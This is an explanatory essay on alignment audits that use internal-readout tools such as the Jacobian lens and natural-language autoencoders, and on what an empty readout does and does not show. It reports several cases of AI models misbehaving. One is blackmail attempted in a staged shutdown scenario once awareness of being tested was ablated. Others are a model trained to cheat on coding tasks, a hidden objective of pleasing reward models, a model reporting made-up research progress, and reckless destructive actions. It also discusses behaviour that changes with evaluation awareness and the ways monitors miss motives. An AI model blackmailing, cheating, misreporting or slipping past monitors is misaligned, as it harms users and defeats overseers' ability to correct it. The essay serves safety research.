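| Model described | Questions about the text answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims contradicted or unsupported by the text |
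|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Descriptions can be informative even if most of their claims are unsupported. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it gave several wrong names.

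The last column probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation, because the judge checks claims only against the text so far. The judge could mark a correct statement about what the model predicts will come next as unsupported, and the verbaliser's early training encourages such statements.

### Does broader description mean more invention?

Free text can be wrong in more ways than a word list because it can make more detailed claims, such as one about an invented king. It is less clear whether training for better reconstruction makes this problem worse.

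Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the descriptions became more informative. Removing true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, which might lead further training to favour true claims. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the variance explained and an index of description quality that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. Both increased, so the correlations don't measure confabulation alone.

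*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lek et al., 2026) explains how the training can fail to reward a true but incomplete statement. All activations are rescaled to length 1, so the squared error depends only on the angle between the original and the reconstruction. It is 0 for the same direction, 2 for a perpendicular one and 4 for the opposite one. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. Without a description, the lowest possible average error is 2. The statement "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right cancel out on average, so the lowest average error is still 2. A verbaliser that knew only that the activation was horizontal would get the same average error by writing "left" or "right" at random.

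Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps. On the same three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of confabulation. Some of the conflict between breadth and accuracy therefore comes from the training goal. But Flow-NLA still rewards descriptions for helping to predict the activation, rather than for being accurate about the text, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction must increase confabulation.

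Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deal with this by reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, which are more likely to be true. They could establish the link between recurrence and truth only for claims about the input text, which can be checked against that text, and not for claims about what the model is thinking.

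## Auditing for hidden motives: what an empty readout shows

Before releasing a model, developers run an alignment audit to check whether it deceives users, sabotages work or pursues goals it doesn't disclose. The model's text can be misleading, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Auditors also use internal readouts for this reason. A suspicious word in a readout gives them something to investigate, but if they see nothing suspicious, they have to decide how reassuring that is.

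*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several audits using the Jacobian lens, some on Claude models and some on models that researchers trained to misbehave.

### A test that the model recognised

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as a company's email assistant. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model has written anything, "leverage" and "scandal" appear in the lens readings as it reads about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appear at the shutdown notice. "Fake" and "fictional" also appear early in the prompt, which suggests that the model has recognised the situation as staged.

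To test whether this recognition affects what the model does, Gurnee and colleagues listed 28 tokens such as "fictional", "scenario" and "benchmark". They removed the lens directions for these tokens in the workspace layers at every position. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without this ablation.

| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
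| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused to blackmail anyone and gave ethical reasons for refusing, so recognising the test was only one cause of its good behaviour.

In his invited response to the paper, Neel Nanda offers a simpler explanation for part of the result. Lens directions make the model produce certain words, so removing them may just stop it from writing "this scenario is a test" in its reasoning. Without that sentence, the model might reason differently from there. He suspects that banning the words from the output would also have substantially reduced the stated awareness. But he still expects some real effect, because the unablated model never attempted blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test.

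Those runs make up 29% of the 180, or about 52. If the model had attempted blackmail in them as often as it did after the ablation, the chance of seeing no attempts would be about 0.93⁵², or 2%. The missing sentence is therefore unlikely to explain everything, although the evidence is weaker if most of the 52 runs came from one or two of the six prompts.

### What zero out of 180 rules out

Without the ablation, the auditors would have had a clean result of no blackmail in 180 runs. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)¹⁸⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

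p = 1 − 0.05^(1/180) ≈ 1.7%

A model that attempts blackmail in one of every 60 such situations would thus pass the test about one time in twenty.

The 180 runs aren't fully independent, because they come from only six prompts. The 1.7% limit still holds for the average rate on those six prompts, but it doesn't apply to other blackmail scenarios. We learn much less about other scenarios from running one prompt 30 times than from running 30 different prompts once each.

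In the extreme case, a scenario leads to blackmail either every time or never. The 180 runs then amount to six trials, and the limit becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39% of scenarios. The truth is probably between this case and full independence. If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same prompt, the 180 runs count as about 46 independent runs, and the limit is about 6%.

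All these limits also assume that the model will meet similar conditions later. In most runs, it wrote that it was being tested. The ablation suggests that it would behave somewhat worse in a convincing scenario, but more runs in an unconvincing one can't show how much worse.

### A model trained to cheat on coding tasks

Gurnee et al. ran two further audits on models whose hidden motives they already knew. Their colleagues had trained the first model on invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then with reinforcement learning on coding problems, where it learned to cheat often. Later safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved on coding tasks it carried out as an agent.

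The researchers compared the model at three stages (after the documents, after the coding practice and after the safety training) with a baseline that had gone through none of this. All four received 40 ordinary coding requests. Half showed a test the code had to pass, and the other half just asked for a function. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's top ten.

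One request was for a function that checks credit card numbers. There was no test to cheat on, and the baseline's readout contained harmless words such as "code" and "request". At all three later stages, the top words included "fake", "fraud" and "hidden".

The result depended on where the researchers looked. The deception words were most common when the researchers made the response begin with "I" and read the lens at that word, and less common, on average, over the first 20 tokens of a response the model wrote freely. On prompts that had nothing to do with coding, they found no signal at any stage. They consider this consistent with misbehaviour that is specific to coding. But an auditor who didn't know the model's history and asked only general questions would have got an empty readout from a model that cheats.

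The deception words are also hard to interpret when they do appear. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents them as evidence of a malicious goal. But they were already common after the first stage, when the model had read about cheating but hadn't yet practised it, so they may partly reflect an association between coding and cheating that the model learned from the documents. The words did become more common when the model learned to cheat and less common after the safety training, which supports Anthropic's interpretation.

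### A hidden objective in two words

The second model had learned to seek high scores from reward models, which automatically grade a model's responses during training. It had also learned that reward models give higher scores to responses with certain oddities, such as chocolate in recipes, and that it should include these oddities without revealing why.

Gurnee and colleagues tried neutral prompts ("What is 17 times 23?"), prompts that invite one of the oddities (a recipe for banana bread), and questions about the model itself. At the start of the response, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for all three kinds of prompt. They never appeared in a baseline model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word when applied to the misaligned model at the same positions.

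This comparison is valuable because we know the logit lens missed an objective that the model had. An auditor using only that lens couldn't have distinguished this model from one without the objective. The Jacobian lens could fail in the same way on another model, and the auditor would again see nothing unusual.

Nanda is very impressed by this result, because finding the objective had originally taken many researchers a while. But he warns that narrow training tends to distort a model's internals, for instance by making them represent the trained subject all the time. A motive learned as a small part of ordinary training might leave a much fainter trace. The researchers also knew which two words to look for. Someone who didn't would have seen "reward" and "bias" in a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and wouldn't have been led to chocolate.

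### Hits are easier to use than misses

A suspicious word can be useful even if the lens misses most other things. In an audit of Opus 4.5, the model searched for recent interpretability research and received fake results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. At the fake results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken them for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on first reading. Auditors can test such an idea by other means, so it doesn't matter much where it came from.

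Auditors have to expect false alarms. Nanda predicts many, both from errors in the method and from people misreading the results. A word in a readout shows, on its own, only that the activation promotes that word. A comparison with a baseline model can link the word to the model's training, and an intervention can link it to the model's behaviour.

An auditor can conclude from an empty readout that a motive is absent only if the readout would have shown it. The motive would have to be active at the positions and layers the auditor examined, pass through the J-space, have a name in the model's vocabulary, and be recognisable to whoever reads the list. If any of these conditions fails, the readout will look the same as it would for a model without the motive.

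For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there. They point out that training might reinforce a misaligned behaviour until it becomes a fixed circuit that bypasses the J-space, as the circuit for line-breaking does. They also note that a plan's key concept may have no single-token name.

In one of their own experiments, an automated investigator drew the stronger conclusion anyway. They gave the investigator, a copy of Opus 4.6, access to lens readings and asked it to assess 18 claims about what another copy had been thinking. One claim came from the natural-language autoencoders' descriptions of the conversation that the model answered in Russian. According to this claim, the model took the user for a Russian speaker from the start, before the word "vodka" appeared. The investigator found no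 Russian words in the lens at those early positions and answered "No".

It had looked at the top 25 words in a single layer. Its instructions for the lens covered when to trust a word that appears, but not how to interpret a word's absence. The claim might be false, since it rests on another fallible readout. Either way, "No" was too strong an answer, and "not found" would have been accurate.

### A word list that covers only part of the effect

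Many of these audits search for a fixed list of words. Gurnee and colleagues found out how much such a list can miss when they tested a new training method, which was meant to change how a model behaves by changing what it would say if someone interrupted it.

The researchers took 10,000 partly finished tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" to each. They had Haiku 4.5 write answers based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. They then trained the model to give these answers without seeing the principles. The training covered only the answers, and the later tests never included such questions.

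One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent, after failing to find a software bug, had planted a fake one. The model had to write a progress summary. The other used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to mislead the user, for instance by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. A language model graded the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive).

The training made the model much more honest on both tests and brought words such as "ethical" and "truth" into the lens readings. For each test, the researchers took the tokens that had risen most and kept those on a list of words about ethics and reflection, which left 176 tokens for the fake bugs and 63 for the role-plays. They then ablated the lens vectors for these tokens in both the original and trained models.

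| Test | Original | Trained | Original, ablated | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive roles | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the fake bugs, the training had lowered the score by 0.18, and the ablation raised it by 0.15, undoing 83% of the improvement. On the role-plays, the training had lowered the score by 0.33, and the ablation raised it by 0.18, undoing 55%.

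The 55% figure may be too high, because the ablation also made the original model more deceptive on the role-plays, raising its score from 0.38 to 0.48. If we compare the two ablated models, the trained one still scores 0.25 lower, which is about three quarters of the original improvement. On the fake bugs, the same comparison leaves only 0.03 of the 0.18 improvement, or a sixth. The listed words therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the fake bugs, but only between a quarter and just over half of it on the role-plays.

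Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest passes through J-space contents that weren't on their list, or through changes that the lens doesn't capture. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. The list fell short even though the researchers drew it up from the same role-plays they tested it on. An auditor who writes a list in advance, for a motive nobody has seen yet, can expect to miss more.

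### How recall depends on the test set

Recall is the share of the relevant concepts that a readout finds. An example with invented numbers shows how a high measured recall can go with a low real one. Suppose a lens finds 90% of the concepts that have a single-word name in its vocabulary. Suppose also that these make up 40% of the concepts that matter in an audit, and that the lens finds none of the others. The overall recall is then

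0.9 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.36

A researcher who tests the lens only on single-word concepts will measure 90%, while an auditor who relies on it will get 36%.

The main tests of the Jacobian lens involved this kind of selection. When Gurnee and colleagues compared it with older lenses, they used only single-token intermediates and knew beforehand which concept to look for and at which position. These choices are reasonable for comparing lenses, but the scores don't measure how often the lens finds other concepts, such as the longer words on which it did much worse.

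Nanda's replication used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for whole phrases. When the model reads an ambiguous sentence, such as a line that could be either prose or a song, the lens shows tokens that mean "what does this mean" or "this sentence". Preliminary evidence suggests that they play a causal role in resolving the ambiguity. Nanda suspects that models trained mainly on English have similar representations, which the lens can't show because no English token expresses them.

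Recall also determines how much an empty readout should reassure us. Suppose an auditor starts out with a 10% suspicion that a model has a certain motive, and the lens never gives false alarms. If it would detect the motive 90% of the time, an empty readout lowers the suspicion to 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. If it would detect the motive 36% of the time, the suspicion falls only to 0.064/0.964, or 6.6%. (Recall for concepts isn't quite the same as the chance of detecting a motive, because a motive may involve several concepts and finding one of them could be enough.)

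Checking more transcripts helps only if the misses are random. Suppose the lens flags none of 180 independent transcripts. At 95% confidence, it would flag at most 1.7% of all such transcripts. If it detects 36% of the cases in which the motive is active, the motive could still be active in up to about 4.6% of transcripts. But if the lens can't identify the motive, it would flag none of a million transcripts either, so the empty readouts set no limit on how often the motive is active.

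### Internal readouts in system cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing their tests and the risks they found. Anthropic used internal readouts for these assessments before it presented the Jacobian lens. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of its work on Claude Mythos Preview, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one middle layer of a snapshot from the model's later training. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Such an autoencoder may lack features that are active only in other layers or that formed after the snapshot.

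In the published examples, readouts mostly help to interpret behaviour that other tests had already revealed. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This finding, which rests on something the analyses detected rather than on an empty readout, made the behaviour look worse.

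The assessment of Opus 4.7 shows that examining a model's internals can raise a concern that its transcripts don't. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a secondhand summary, fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the main behavioural audit mentioned evaluation. Yet when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed further work and released the model before fully resolving it.

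Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and its card for Mythos 5 notes that a model can be aware of being evaluated without saying so. Counting such statements is therefore a poor way to compare how much different models' good behaviour depends on recognising tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 comes closest to a clean result, reporting "no new concerning alignment properties". This is an overall verdict relative to earlier models, not a claim that an empty readout proves the absence of hidden motives. To support such a claim, Anthropic would need to know how often its readouts miss motives that are known to be there. Gurnee and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how much of a model's safety-relevant reasoning the Jacobian lens covers.

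### Cheap monitors and overlapping misses

An incomplete monitor can still be worth running if it takes little compute. Reading the lens takes so little that developers could apply it to every transcript and send the suspicious ones to a slower, more thorough method.

Gurnee and colleagues tried something similar on audit transcripts of Opus 4.6, scoring positions by how strongly the lens promoted "fictional" and "simulation" compared with a hundred unrelated words. A separate method based on natural-language autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The lens score ranked a randomly chosen flagged position above an unflagged one 85% of the time.

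Suppose a threshold on this score selects 75% of the flagged positions and 20% of the others. (These numbers are invented but roughly fit the 85%.) It would select about 18,900 positions, including about 150 of the 198 flagged ones. Using the lens as a filter would be reasonable, since the thorough method would have only a fifth as many positions to check, though a quarter of the flagged ones would be missed. The lens would be very bad at identifying flagged positions by itself, because more than 99% of its selections would be false alarms.

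Running several monitors together can reduce misses. Suppose the lens misses 64% of hidden motives, as in the example above, and a second monitor misses 50%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.64 × 0.5, or 32%, of the motives, so together they catch 68%. If the lens catches only motives that the second monitor also catches, the two together catch 50%, the same as the second monitor alone.

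We can't assume that the lens and the autoencoders miss things independently. Nanda sees their agreement as some support for both, but he expects their results to be correlated because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space. We also can't learn about the positions that both miss from their agreement on the positions they flag. To measure how often each tool fails and how often both fail together, researchers would need many models with known motives, like the one that pleases reward models.

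Different monitors can also rely on the same model or model family to interpret their results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that the evaluators in that assessment came largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The experiment with the automated investigator has the same weakness, because Opus 4.6 was studying Opus 4.6 whether it used the lens, a sparse autoencoder or natural-language autoencoders.

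Tools with different weaknesses can complement each other. One sparse autoencoder feature was most active on technical and scientific prose, so an auditor going by those texts might have labelled it "technical exposition". When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the feature's direction, they got "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Suppressing the feature in the blackmail scenario reduced the number of runs in which the model's output described the situation as a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. The autoencoder had found the direction, and the lens gave it a better label. But if auditors use the lens to label all their features, the lens's mistakes will carry over into the labels, and the two tools will be more likely to miss the same things.

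Nanda sees tools like the lens as a complement and backup to monitoring the reasoning that a model writes down. The two should often miss different things, since monitoring covers written steps and the lens covers some of the silent ones. But both depend on the model deliberating in some form. If training has turned a harmful behaviour into a habit, the model may not need to deliberate, and both methods could miss the behaviour every time. Auditors would then have to look for it in what the model does, for example by testing the code it writes.
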